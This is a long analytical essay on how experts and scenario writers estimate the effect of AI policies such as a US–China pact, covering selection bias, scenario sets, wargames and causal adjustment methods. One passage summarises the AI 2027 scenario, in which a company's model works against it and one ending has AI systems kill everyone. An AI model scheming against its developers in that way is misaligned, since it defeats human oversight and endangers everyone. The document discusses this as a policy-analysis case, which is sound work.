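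Ordinary English allows both readings. In 1970 the philosopher Ernest Adams drew attention to pairs of sentences such as "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" and "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Nearly everyone accepts the first, because somebody shot Kennedy, but accepting the second requires believing that a second assassin was waiting nearby. "If the United States adopts restrictions" has the grammar of the first sentence, but a policy adviser usually needs to know what would happen if the United States adopted them, as in the second.

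Respondents' explanations give some support to the defence. In the 2023 workshop, participants thought it 68% likely that more than ten developers would be at the frontier in 2030 if the US restricted compute, and 51% likely otherwise. One reason they gave was that the leading companies couldn't use compute to race ahead, which is a claim about what the restrictions would do. Similarly, members of the 2026 panel argued that faster AI progress raises risk because society has less time to adapt.

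In other cases people clearly treat the condition as evidence. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about the consequences of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. The experts generally took the acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and forecast extreme social change on that basis. The superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied this. Two people who agreed about the effects of acceleration itself could therefore give different forecasts because they had imagined different worlds. METR also found signs that participants had understood the concepts differently, despite long and careful definitions.

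Karger and colleagues accept that their respondents may have pictured different abilities under the label "rapid". They doubt that this mattered much, because those who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This suggests that respondents pictured similar scenarios, but it doesn't show whether they also made inferences about what had caused the scenario.

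They also checked whether each person's conditional forecasts were consistent with that person's overall forecast. This could identify someone who read the questions causally, because conditional probabilities must average to the overall probability and causal answers need not. But the difference may be tiny. For the first invented pact, with an 18.5% chance of adoption, the conditional forecasts average to 32.3% and the interventional ones to 32.8%. Few people can report a risk of catastrophe to the nearest half point.

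In a small workshop, the median can depend on how one person reads the question. For example, five participants might agree about how API restrictions work, but three answer evidentially and say 60%, 67% and 67%, while two answer causally and both say 85%. The median is then 67%. If one of the participants who said 67% had read the question causally and said 85%, the median would have been 85%, and the apparent benefit of the restrictions would have fallen from 23 points to 5.

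Nobody seems to have tested directly how experts read such questions, though it would be easy. An organiser could randomly give half the respondents the usual wording, "if the United States adopts API restrictions by 2027", and ask the other half to suppose that a court has unexpectedly imposed the same restrictions on a government that had no plans for them. Similar answers would suggest that respondents read the usual wording causally or expected little selection. To distinguish between these explanations, the organiser could ask everyone to explain in a sentence why the risk differs with and without restrictions, then count how many mention the restrictions and how many mention the kind of government that would adopt them.

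## Written AI scenarios and tabletop exercises

A survey respondent who reads "if the United States adopts restrictions" can imagine almost any U.S. government adopting them. A scenario writer has to choose one and explain how it came to act, so readers can see the circumstances in which the strategy is adopted.

A writer can put a strategy into such a story in two ways. The first is to change one decision at a certain date, leave everything before it alone, and follow events from there, which resembles an intervention. The second is to go back several years and add whatever would have made the decision likely, such as protests, a frightening incident or a more cautious president. This reintroduces selection bias, because protests and cautious presidents also affect the risk in other ways.

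The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that people ordinarily use the first method when they ask what would have happened. They imagine a past that matches the real one until shortly before the event, then departs from it slightly. Philosophers call the other method backtracking, as in "if the two governments had signed, they must have trusted each other by then".

### One decision, two endings

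*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, mostly uses the first method. In late 2027 a fictional American company finds signs that its most advanced model is working against it, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps using the model, and AI systems eventually kill everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and switches to models whose reasoning people can follow. Humans survive, but a small group holds enormous power.

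Both endings share the same models and the same Chinese rival up to the committee's decision, so a calmer rival or a more alarmed public cannot explain why one turns out better. The committee could also plausibly have gone either way, which makes the story useful to an advocate, who wants to know about such marginal worlds.

The endings still don't show how much risk the slowdown removes, because each describes only one of the many possible futures after the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if the committee carries on and 60% if it slows down. A writer could honestly illustrate the first choice with a disaster and the second with a narrow escape. Readers might then think slowing down removes all the risk, rather than 20 percentage points of it.

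AI 2027 does not present its better ending as likely. Zvi compares this ending to a "hail mary pass" that the authors let succeed to show that success is possible in theory. According to a summary of a podcast interview by Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called it a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for.

### The history behind Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* has a much longer run-up, which Kokotajlo describes in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*, an August 2026 interview with Lawfare. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027. By 2028 the AI companies may be spending more on data centres than the United States spends on its military, and AI dominates the presidential election. The candidates argue over several plans, and the winner carries out the plan they campaigned on. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government has also been through several "Mythos moments", named after an Anthropic model,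 and believes events are getting out of control.

This history could bias a forecast in either direction, because its alarming moments raise the baseline risk while its foresighted president and worried voters lower it.

The comparison between Plan A and its rivals has less of this problem. The scenario also outlines what happens if the president tries to sabotage China's AI projects (Plan B), uses America's lead to work on safety (Plan C), races ahead (Plan D) or shuts development down (Plan S). All five plans start from roughly the same situation in 2029, so comparing them doesn't require assuming a more alarmed public for one than for another. But a president who campaigned on racing would probably also appoint different regulators from one who campaigned on a deal. To isolate the plan's effect, a writer would have to let the same president choose each one.

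Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret having almost nothing important happen before the deal with China. He thinks serious domestic regulation would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. 80,000 Hours reports the same view and adds that slowing the United States also slows China, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

Changing the order would also change how much of the reduction in risk is credited to the deal. Suppose the risk is 50% with no new rules, 30% with American rules alone and 15% with both the rules and a deal (all invented numbers, though the last matches Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A). A forecaster would report 15% for either version. In the published version, the deal comes first and brings the rules with it, so signing it lowers the risk by 35 points. In the revised version, the rules have already lowered the risk by 20 points when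 the governments sign, so the deal lowers it by 15.

### The authors' odds

Friedman reports that Plan A's individual authors give it a 3–15% chance, while 80,000 Hours gives 5–20% for "Plan A (or something like it)", which is a broader event and so should be more likely. The 80,000 Hours interview also took place on 27 and 28 July, about three weeks after the scenario came out. The introduction to the Lawfare interview a week later says that Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate of the chance that policymakers adopt the plan. The lower range is probably the better guide to how likely the authors thought the plan was, roughly as written, in early July.

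The odds of adoption limit how unusual the adopting worlds can be, so selection can affect a forecast for those worlds more when adoption is unlikely. In another invented example, 10% of worlds have exceptionally capable governments and a 20% risk of catastrophe without the plan, and the other 90% have a 55% risk. If governments adopt the plan in 5% of worlds, all of those worlds could have exceptionally capable governments, so their average risk without the plan could be as low as 20%. If governments adopt it in 20% of worlds, at least half of those worlds must have ordinary governments, so the average risk without the plan is at least 37.5%.

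But a low chance doesn't prove that selection is strong. Zvi quotes Marius Hobbhahn, whose first reaction was that "too many low probability things have to go right". Some of those things, such as a summit falling in a quiet month, would have no other effect on the risk. Others, such as ten years of competent regulation, would make almost any plan safer.

### Assuming the politics

Friedman objects on several grounds that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on. The first is bargaining. Plan A wins China over with access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Friedman thinks those are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that kept America well ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections can't solve this, because they only show whether each side is keeping its promises.

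He also objects to the idea that Chinese leaders will change their minds once they understand the stakes. They might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect.

His third objection is that each country gains the other's strengths. The American government gains Chinese-style control over industry, although Congress, the courts and private owners would have a say, and China gains American-style openness to auditors. This affects the forecast as well as feasibility, because an American government that could direct its AI companies so quickly could also stop a dangerous training run by itself. If the two governments had these abilities beforehand, some of the safety in the story would exist without the deal.

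A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement saw a different gap. By 2028 the politicians in the story see AI as a race to superintelligence with China, which the commenter thought was far from how candidates think today. The commenter added that if voters were that worried about AI, the government might simply take over the companies, noting that the United States once banned alcohol outright. Countries alarmed enough to adopt Plan A may therefore often choose something else, and a fair estimate of the plan's effect would have to count those alternatives as part of what happens without it.

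Kokotajlo and his coauthors reply that they are making a recommendation. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Zvi quotes him as saying that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) had already explained why the project uses a story: many proposals sound sensible in the abstract but run into difficulties once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the world.

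This defence seems partly right. An adviser to a government has to suppose that the government takes the advice, just as we calculate an interventional probability by supposing that the policy is in place. The advice isn't addressed to China, so the adviser has to predict China's response. The authors follow this rule fairly well. According to Astral Codex Ten, they argue that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race. Friedman's first two objections therefore concern whether that prediction is sound.

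The story assumes that the United States adopts Plan A and that every later American decision is a good one. The rule allows only the first assumption. The later decisions depend partly on the plan and partly on who happens to be in office. A reader who wants to know the effect of adopting Plan A needs a version in which the president signs it and then governs about as well as presidents usually do.

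Zvi reports that Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the story, called it an optimistic forecast and complained that readers can't tell the authors' goals from details included for realism. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, pointed to a supplement that separates the two.

Another defence accepts that the necessary political support is unlikely. Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real change happens in a crisis, when governments turn to whatever plausible plan is available. A commenter on a copy of the AI Futures Project's announcement compared this to a card player "playing to our outs", or planning for the few cases in which one can still win. The commenter thought that political will may appear suddenly and a plan must be ready, but that Plan A was too weak to be that plan.

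Someone preparing a plan for possible later use should estimate its effect in worlds where governments might use it, which may be more dangerous than most. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, judges with low confidence that "fire alarms" are increasing at about the rate needed to scare governments into such a deal. If Plan A comes about that way, the scenario should begin after the alarms and include whatever damage they did.

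### Sets of scenarios

Governments and think tanks usually write several scenarios at once. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for British officials to test policies against. For an earlier set, the office took five major uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five. For the new set, the office used the same method with a sixth uncertainty and scored each future from 1 to 5.

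| Scenario | Capability | Global cooperation | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Take-Off | High | Low | Low |

The scenarios leave out any action by the British government. A department can therefore add the same policy to all five and ask what changes, which is close to an intervention. It can't average the results, though, because the office gives no probabilities. Suppose a policy prevents 1 point of risk in each of the first four scenarios and 10 points in Take-Off. Its average benefit is about 1.5 points if Take-Off has a 5% chance and 4.6 points if it has a 40% chance.

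International policy is harder to separate from the other factors. Cooperation varies somewhat independently of capability, since the two middle scenarios have the same capability score and opposite extremes of cooperation. But none of the five scenarios combines the most capable AI with strong cooperation, so they don't show what a pact would achieve during a take-off, which is the case Plan A is meant for.

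Comparing the two middle scenarios doesn't isolate the effect of cooperation either. Security is one point higher in Augmented Growth, where allies share safety standards. But dangerous incidents in that scenario drove progress on technical safety and also pushed countries to cooperate. The incidents are a confounder, and the extra point might have appeared without shared standards. The two scenarios also differ in how many companies lead the field and how much autonomy people give to AI.

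The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, included policy as a variable when it built its five AI scenarios, which range from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid take-off (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). The team started with nine yes-or-no questions, including whether at least 20 countries and regions, among them the United States, China and the European Union, agree to binding limits on AI development. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers, so in principle the team could have compared each world with an agreement to an otherwise identical one without it.

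In practice the team discarded most of them. Some looked implausible, such as an arms race between the United States and China before AI can automate AI research. Others were plausible but less useful to policymakers. The team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, do not lead to large-scale misuse, and said this was not because such futures are unlikely. Open-weight models therefore always lead to misuse in the published scenarios, but this pattern comes from the team's choice of what to write about.

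The team tried to choose causally independent questions and set aside factors further up the causal chain, including a public backlash against AI. The Centre for Future Generations notes that a backlash would make both a safety agreement and a halt to companies' scaling of their models more likely. A backlash is therefore a confounder of the agreement's effect, but it is not among the nine questions.

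Two of the five scenarios, Diplomacy and Arms Race, come close to a branching story because they share the same early history. The team assumed that computing power would at first grow at the same rate in both, and that growth would then slow slightly faster in Diplomacy. But Diplomacy also includes a major AI incident, which slows growth much more. Such an incident would frighten companies even if the talks failed, so isolating the agreement's effect would require a third scenario with the incident but no agreement.

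### Games with human players

In a tabletop exercise, people play the governments and companies, and nobody writes the ending in advance. The AI Futures Project has run its game more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 players and about four hours per session, according to its *About Us* page. Every game starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have escalated to a world war. *AI 2027* drew on more than a dozen early sessions.

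*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two co-authors, is the largest published review of such games. It draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. In the game, teams play the US and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. Over several rounds, they invest in research, choose policies and take secret actions, and the facilitators use dice to decide whether risky moves succeed. The review found that racing was destabilising and that cybersecurity was often decisive. International agreements came up repeatedly but were hard to keep robust. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong incentives to compete.

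That last finding is conditional. Starting every game from the same position removes some of the differences between worlds, but the players still choose their own strategies. Teams that coordinate may include more patient people, or friends. They may also have had lucky dice rolls early on, so that no rival seemed close to winning and there was time to talk. These games might have ended well without an agreement. The opposite bias is possible if players negotiate only after something has gone badly wrong.

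### Assigning the strategy at random

A facilitator could remove this bias by drawing a card before each game to decide whether the two governments start with a signed agreement to limit training runs. Half of the games would start with an agreement and half without. The facilitator would then compare how often each group of games ends in disaster. Games where the agreement collapses in the second round would still count in the agreement group, because excluding them would again select for agreements that last.

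Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and two American weapons laboratories used a similar design in SIGNAL, an online game about three fictional countries. They varied which nuclear weapons the players had and compared how the conflicts developed.

An AI version would need many games. Suppose disaster strikes in 12 of 20 games without the agreement and in 8 of 20 games with it. The agreement appears to reduce the risk of disaster by 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of about 10 points to a reduction of about 50. An organiser would need about 95 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 20-point reduction. Running that many games at the pace of Intelligence Rising would take nearly 18 years. Organisers could learn more from each game by measuring a finer-grained outcome than whether disaster strikes, such as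 how many rounds pass before somebody cheats.

The experiment would measure the effect of the agreement in the game, which depends partly on the rules. If the designers believe that slower progress gives researchers time to make AI safe, they will probably write rules under which it does, so games with an agreement will tend to end better partly because of what the designers believe. The facilitators also need to settle disputed moves without favoring the result they would like, which is difficult if they know the game includes an agreement. It would help to settle these moves with fixed dice tables, or to have a second facilitator who sees only the move.

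The designers supply everything except the players' behaviour, so the experiment could show whether players who inherit an agreement begin to trust each other, whether they look for loopholes, and what they do when a rival pulls ahead. These are important unknowns for a real pact and are hard to study in any other way.

The results might still differ a lot in real governments, because randomisation makes the comparison fair only among the players. The players have volunteered to spend an afternoon thinking about AI, and many of those in the AI Futures Project's game work at AI companies or for members of Congress. They don't answer to voters, and losing has no real consequences for them. Knowing that the game ends in a few hours may also tempt them to gamble in the last round. And because nobody fought for an agreement dealt from a pack of cards, players may abandon it more easily than a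 government would abandon a treaty it had spent two years negotiating.

### Leaving out the failures

Scenarios of success also leave out the cases where no route to success was found, a problem climate economists encountered first. They use computer models to estimate the cost of keeping greenhouse gases below a given level. When the level is very low, some models yield no solution, so the researchers have no cost to report. In *Counting only the hits?* (2010), Massimo Tavoni and Richard Tol showed that reviews of these results underestimate both the cost of strict targets and the uncertainty about it, because only the more optimistic models are left in the average.

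Here is how it works with five invented models. Costs are a share of national income.

| Model | Loose target | Strict target |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Second | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Third | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Fourth | 3.0% | No solution |
| Fifth | 4.0% | No solution |
| Average of reported costs | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The strict target costs 50% more than the looser one in every model that can meet it, but two models can't meet it at all. Its average cost is still lower because the average leaves out those two models. Tavoni and Tol proposed a way to correct for the missing results, and the corrected costs for the most difficult targets varied widely.

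Like a strict target, a deadline for making AI safe limits the success stories to cases where the problem is easier. Suppose that solving alignment would take 2, 5, 10 or 20 years, each equally likely, for an average of 9.25 years. A deal that lasts ten years succeeds in the first three cases, which take an average of 5.7 years. A deal that lasts five years succeeds only in the first two, which take an average of 3.5 years. The shorter deal fails more often, but alignment looks easier in its success stories, so someone who read only those could conclude that a short deal is enough.

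In Plan A's story, about a decade is enough time to solve alignment. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he is not sure a decade would be enough, and that it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. He is counting on a huge number of trustworthy AI researchers that think a hundred times faster than humans. The plan also allows the pause to continue if alignment remains unsolved, but that would help only if the deal survived. The published story follows a future in which the AI researchers are good enough and the deal holds.

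Zvi mentions other outcomes that were considered, including versions in which China cheats aggressively or regulators accept a flawed argument that a model is safe. But a plan passes "scenario scrutiny" if anyone can write one plausible story in which it works, however many drafts failed. A better test would be to give twenty teams the same history up to the day of signing, ask each to write what they think would most likely happen next, and publish all twenty scenarios.

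## A procedure for separating effect from selection

Few organisations would pay for twenty scenarios about one treaty, and no government will decide at random whether to sign it. A forecaster can still estimate the treaty's effect by dividing the question into parts that are easier to judge and then combining the answers. Statisticians developed the arithmetic for records of thousands of patients or workers, but no such records exist for a treaty that governments will attempt once or never, so the forecaster has to estimate every number by judgement.

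### Fixing the attempt

The forecaster starts by writing down who makes the attempt, by when, what it contains and what counts as having made it. For example, the condition might be that the United States and China sign a binding agreement by 31 December 2029 that caps the computing power used to train any one AI model and lets each country inspect the other's data centres. Signing is enough to meet this condition, so the forecast includes futures where the agreement later collapses.

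The date separates possible causes of the attempt, such as an AI incident in 2028, from its possible consequences, such as an incident in 2031. The forecaster shouldn't adjust for these consequences.

It also helps to specify what happens without the pact. That scenario should leave both governments free to pass their own laws, since alarmed governments probably would. The pact's effect is whatever it adds to those laws.

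### Choosing the conditions

The next step is to list the confounders, which are conditions that affect both adoption and the outcome. The forecaster can leave out conditions that affect only one of them. For example, a gap in both leaders' schedules might make a signing more likely without changing the risk in any other way. The difficulty of making AI safe greatly affects the risk, but it can't influence the decision if nobody has seen any sign of it by 2029.

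A causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, makes the sorting easier. A simple one for the pact might contain these chains:

- danger from AI → incidents → public alarm → pact
- danger from AI → catastrophe
- public alarm → domestic rules → catastrophe
- pact → limits on training → catastrophe

The last chain is the effect the forecaster wants to measure. But two other routes also connect the pact to catastrophe. Judea Pearl calls them back-door paths because they start by going backwards along an arrow. One goes back to public alarm and then forward through domestic rules to catastrophe. The other goes back through public alarm and incidents to the danger, which leads directly to catastrophe.

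Pearl's back-door criterion tests whether adjusting for a set of conditions will remove the bias. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) gives two requirements. First, none of the conditions may be a consequence of the strategy. Second, together they must block every back-door path. Public alarm alone passes the test here, because both back-door paths run through it. Domestic rules alone fail, because they leave the path through danger open. They would also fail the first requirement if the pact led governments to write new rules.

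The calculation that follows is an ordinary statistical adjustment. According to *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), the diagram mainly adds a criterion for choosing what to adjust for. That choice is reliable only if the arrows are correct. For example, if the president also reads secret test results, danger can lead to a pact without alarming the public, and adjusting for alarm is no longer enough.

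*An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) warns that a badly chosen adjustment can open new spurious paths, so it may not be safest to adjust for everything that happens before the signing. In this invented example, the pact has no effect on the risk of catastrophe. Half of all worlds have a thaw in relations between Washington and Beijing and, independently, half have a dangerous flaw in the leading AI models. Governments sign in 60% of worlds with a thaw and 10% of the others. The risk of catastrophe is 40% with the flaw and 10% without it, so it averages 25% whether or not governments sign.

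Now suppose that the leaders hold a summit if there is a thaw, a flaw or both, and that the summit changes nothing. Among worlds with a summit, the risk is 26.2% with the pact and 32.9% without it, so adjusting for the summit makes a useless pact look helpful. This happens because, when leaders meet but don't sign, there was probably no thaw, in which case the flaw must have led to the summit.

(The criterion is slightly too strict. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (2012) points out that some sets of conditions fail it and still give the right answer.)

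The list also has to be short. One yes-or-no condition requires seven separate judgements from the forecaster, two require 15, and five require 127, so most people should probably stop at two or three.

### Combining the forecasts

The forecaster then estimates how likely each kind of world is, how likely governments are to adopt the pact in each, and the risk in each with and without it. In the example with alarmed and indifferent worlds, 30% of worlds are alarmed. Governments adopt the pact in 50% of alarmed worlds and 5% of indifferent ones. In alarmed worlds, the risk is 10% with the pact and 20% without it, and in indifferent worlds it is 35% with the pact and 40% without it.

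If the list of conditions meets the back-door criterion, the interventional probability is

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | A, z) × P(z)

where z is a kind of world and Σ means adding up over all the kinds. This is called standardisation. For the pact it gives

With the pact: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 35% = 27.5%

Without it: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 40% = 34%

and the difference is the average effect of 6.5 points. The ordinary conditional forecast differs only in its weights, P(z | A), which are each kind's share of adopting worlds.

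Other weights answer other questions:

| Worlds of interest | Alarmed share | Risk with the pact | Risk without it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All worlds | 30% | 27.5% | 34.0% | 6.5 points |
| Adopting worlds | 81% | 14.7% | 23.8% | 9.1 points |
| Non-adopting worlds | 18% | 30.4% | 36.3% | 5.9 points |
| Alarmed worlds only | 100% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 points |

An advocate would use the mix of worlds that a campaign could tip.

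The seven numbers can also be checked against a direct forecast. Together they imply an 18.5% chance of adoption and a 14.7% risk of catastrophe if governments adopt the pact. Suppose the forecaster, asked directly, had earlier put that risk at 8%. No weighted average of 10% and 35% can be as low as 8%, so either one of the risks is too high or the forecaster was thinking of some other favourable condition, such as trust, that is missing from the list.

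### Near misses

A forecaster can also estimate the baseline risk with a near-miss question. Suppose 66 of 100 US senators vote to ratify the pact, one short of the required two thirds, because one supporter changed sides over a road-building bill. How likely is catastrophe now? The question keeps the public alarm, the willing leaders and the years of negotiation, and removes only the pact. It gives an unrelated reason for the failure because people may otherwise imagine one that affects the risk, such as a leaked report that China was cheating.

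Researchers make the same comparison with real data in a regression discontinuity, which sets cases just above a cut-off against cases just below it. The economist David Lee used close elections to the US House. Districts where a party barely wins should be much like those where it barely loses, so later differences are mostly effects of winning. Lee found that a narrow win raised the party's chance of winning the seat at the next election by roughly 40 percentage points.

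Even close results aren't always luck. Later researchers found that the winners of the closest House races tended to have more money and experience than the losers. The same could be true of a close treaty vote, because Senate leaders count votes in advance and may delay a vote they expect to lose. A narrow win might then be a sign of competent leaders, who would also handle AI better in other ways.

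The answer to the near-miss question describes only worlds where the vote is close, so it leaves out a world where a pact passes with 95 votes after a deadly incident. Suppose we add to the example that the vote is close in 20% of alarmed worlds and 5% of indifferent ones. Alarmed worlds then make up 63% of close votes, and the risk in close-vote worlds is 27.4% without the pact and 19.2% with it. This reduction of 8.2 points lies between the average reduction for all worlds and the average for adopting worlds.

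Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, objects to this style of research. Regression discontinuity gives credible results at most for cases near the threshold, and he thinks economists who settle for it sacrifice relevance for certitude. His criticism seems right for a government that doesn't know whether its own situation resembles a close vote, but not for an advocate trying to win the last two senators' votes.

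The near-miss question is most useful to a forecaster as a check on the list of conditions. Someone who holds the beliefs above should answer about 27%. If they say 15%, they must think that governments which come so close to a pact are safer for some reason not on the list, and they should work out what it is. To cover all adopting worlds, the question can instead describe a pact that both governments were certain to conclude, whether narrowly or easily, until an accident stopped it.

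### Conditions missing from the list

Some conditions will always be missing, and sensitivity analysis shows how strong they would have to be to change the conclusion. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied in 1959 with an early sensitivity analysis. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so if smoking were harmless, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody knew of anything like that.

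Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a stricter limit. Let a be how many times more common the hidden condition is in one group than in the other, and b how many times it multiplies the risk. The condition can explain a ratio between the two groups' risks of at most

a × b / (a + b − 1)

If a and b are equal, they must both reach the E-value to explain an observed ratio R completely:

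E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

If a and b differ, the larger one must still be at least as large as the E-value. For smoking, R is 9 and the E-value is about 17.5. When a policy appears to lower the risk, R is the risk without the policy divided by the risk with it.

In the 2023 workshop, the forecast chance of self-improving agents was 90% without restrictions on API access and 67% with them. R is 1.34 and the E-value is 2.0, which is low. As an invented example, suppose that companies guard their models loosely in every world without restrictions and in half of the worlds with them. Suppose also that self-improvement is 90% likely where they guard models loosely and 45% likely elsewhere. Even if restrictions had no effect, the forecasts would then be 90% and 67.5%, almost the same as the workshop's.

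For the invented pact, the raw forecasts of 36.3% and 14.7% give an E-value of 4.4. The E-value concerns only whether a hidden condition could explain the whole gap. Indifference is 4.3 times as common in worlds without the pact and multiplies the risk by at most 3.5, so it can't explain the whole gap, but selection still accounts for more than half of the 21.6 points.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, set no cut-off for a large E-value, because it depends on the subject and on what the researcher has already adjusted for. They also think that a reasonable estimate is probably impossible if three or four important confounders are known but unmeasured. An AI pact could easily have that many, so the forecaster should adjust for the most important ones first and use the E-value for the remaining confounding.

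Paul Rosenbaum's method suits that later stage. The researcher starts with cases that look alike and assumes that hidden differences could multiply the odds of adoption by up to some factor, usually written Γ. The odds are the chance of adoption divided by the chance of non-adoption. The researcher then raises Γ until the conclusion no longer holds.

In alarmed worlds without the pact, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, or odds of 0.25. If Γ is 2, alarmed worlds that adopted the pact could have had between half and twice those odds without it, which means a risk between 11% and 33%. Their risk with the pact is 10%, so the pact removes between 1 and 23 percentage points. If Γ is 2.25, the pact might have no effect. In indifferent worlds, where the risk is only 5 points lower with the pact, the same is true at a Γ of 1.24.

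### Worst-case bounds

Charles Manski's approach is to begin with no assumptions about selection and see what is left. The interventional probability is an average over worlds that adopt the policy and worlds that don't:

P(Y | do(A)) = P(A) × P(Y | A) + P(not A) × P(Y₁ | not A)

Nobody observes the last term, the risk in non-adopting worlds if they had adopted the policy. *Partial Identification*, an online tutorial, explains that for a yes-or-no outcome this term must lie between 0 and 1, and that substituting those two values gives the best and worst cases.

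The workshop gave API restrictions a 7% chance and self-improvement a 67% chance if they were adopted. The bounds are therefore

Lowest: 0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 0% = 4.7%

Highest: 0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 100% = 97.7%

We can infer almost nothing from the 67% about what restrictions would do in general, because it covers only 7% of worlds. The 90% forecast covers the other 93%, so the chance of self-improvement without restrictions is much better known: it is between 83.7% and 90.7%. Restrictions could lower the chance of self-improvement by as much as 86 percentage points or raise it by as much as 14.

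Further assumptions narrow the range:

| Assumption | Chance of self-improvement if restrictions were imposed |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% to 97.7% |
| Restrictions never cause self-improvement | 4.7% to 88.4% |
| Adopting worlds are at least as safe as others, with or without restrictions | 67.0% to 97.7% |
| Both of these | 67.0% to 88.4% |
| Adopting worlds are at least as dangerous as others, with or without restrictions | 4.7% to 67.0% |

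If restrictions never cause self-improvement, its chance in non-adopting worlds would be at most 90% with restrictions, which lowers the top of the range. If adopting worlds are safer, that chance would be at least 67%, which raises the bottom. Under both assumptions, restrictions reduce the chance by 0 to 23 points, so their effect is at most the raw gap.

If governments tend to adopt restrictions in more dangerous worlds, perhaps after a warning shot, the raw gap between the conditional forecasts is a lower bound on the effect of restrictions. A forecaster who knows only the direction of selection can therefore still bound the effect.

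An instrument narrows the range in another way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator retires for health reasons and a supporter of restrictions takes over a key committee. Adoption becomes 60% likely, and self-improvement is 75% likely if restrictions pass. The range in those worlds is 45% to 85%. If the retirement affects nothing else, the same range applies to all worlds and is less than half as wide as before. *Going beyond LATE* (Chen, Flores and Flores-Lagunes, 2016) combines an instrument with assumptions about direction, much like those in the table, to bound the benefits of Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young Americans. *Threshold Crossing Models and Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Shaikh and Vytlacil, 2005) derives bounds for people who take part once their willingness passes a threshold, which would suit governments that differ in their reluctance to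 sign.

Manski describes the trade-off as a law: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." Even when the range stays wide, he would have a government choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Rejecting the restrictions could leave the risk as much as 86 points higher than imposing them would, while imposing them could raise it by at most 14 points, so this rule favours imposing them if they have no other drawbacks. However, when the risk is already near 90%, almost any untried policy would pass the same test, even one unrelated to AI. The rule is more useful after the forecaster has narrowed the range.

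### How well adjustment has worked

Researchers can test adjustment where someone has also run an experiment. The best-known test uses the National Supported Work programme of the 1970s, which gave Americans with very poor job prospects up to twelve months of training. Its organisers randomly assigned about half of the people in the evaluation to a control group. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes what followed.

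In 1986 Robert LaLonde replaced the experimental controls with people from national surveys, as a researcher without an experiment would have had to do. The experiment had shown that the programme raised men's earnings by about $886 a year. With the survey groups, the standard adjustments of the time gave very different estimates, many large and negative. The men in the surveys had earned an average of $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, compared with about $3,000 for those in the programme, and the adjustments couldn't correct for that difference.

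Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba were more hopeful in 1999. They used the men for whom they had an extra year of earnings data and estimated each man's chance of joining the programme, known as a propensity score. They then discarded people in the surveys who were unlike anyone in the programme. Their estimates came close to the experimental figure of $1,794 for these men.

Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd found that this success didn't carry over to LaLonde's original sample. Imbens and Xu got mostly negative estimates for that sample, even with modern methods. They also ran a placebo test on the men Dehejia and Wahba had used, estimating the programme's effect on earnings in 1975, before the programme began. The true effect was zero, but every method gave a large negative estimate. The close match in 1999 may therefore have been partly luck, and a researcher without the experimental result couldn't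 have known that the estimate matched it.

In October 2026, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues published a much larger test, *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, which compared adjusted estimates with the results of 37 randomised trials of job programmes. They used tax records covering 327 million American adults and trained a machine learning model on people outside the programmes to predict what participants would have earned if they hadn't taken part. The correlation between the adjusted and experimental estimates was 0.93. For Year Up United, a training programme for young adults, the adjusted estimate of the effect on earnings was $10,116 a year and the trial's was $9,627.

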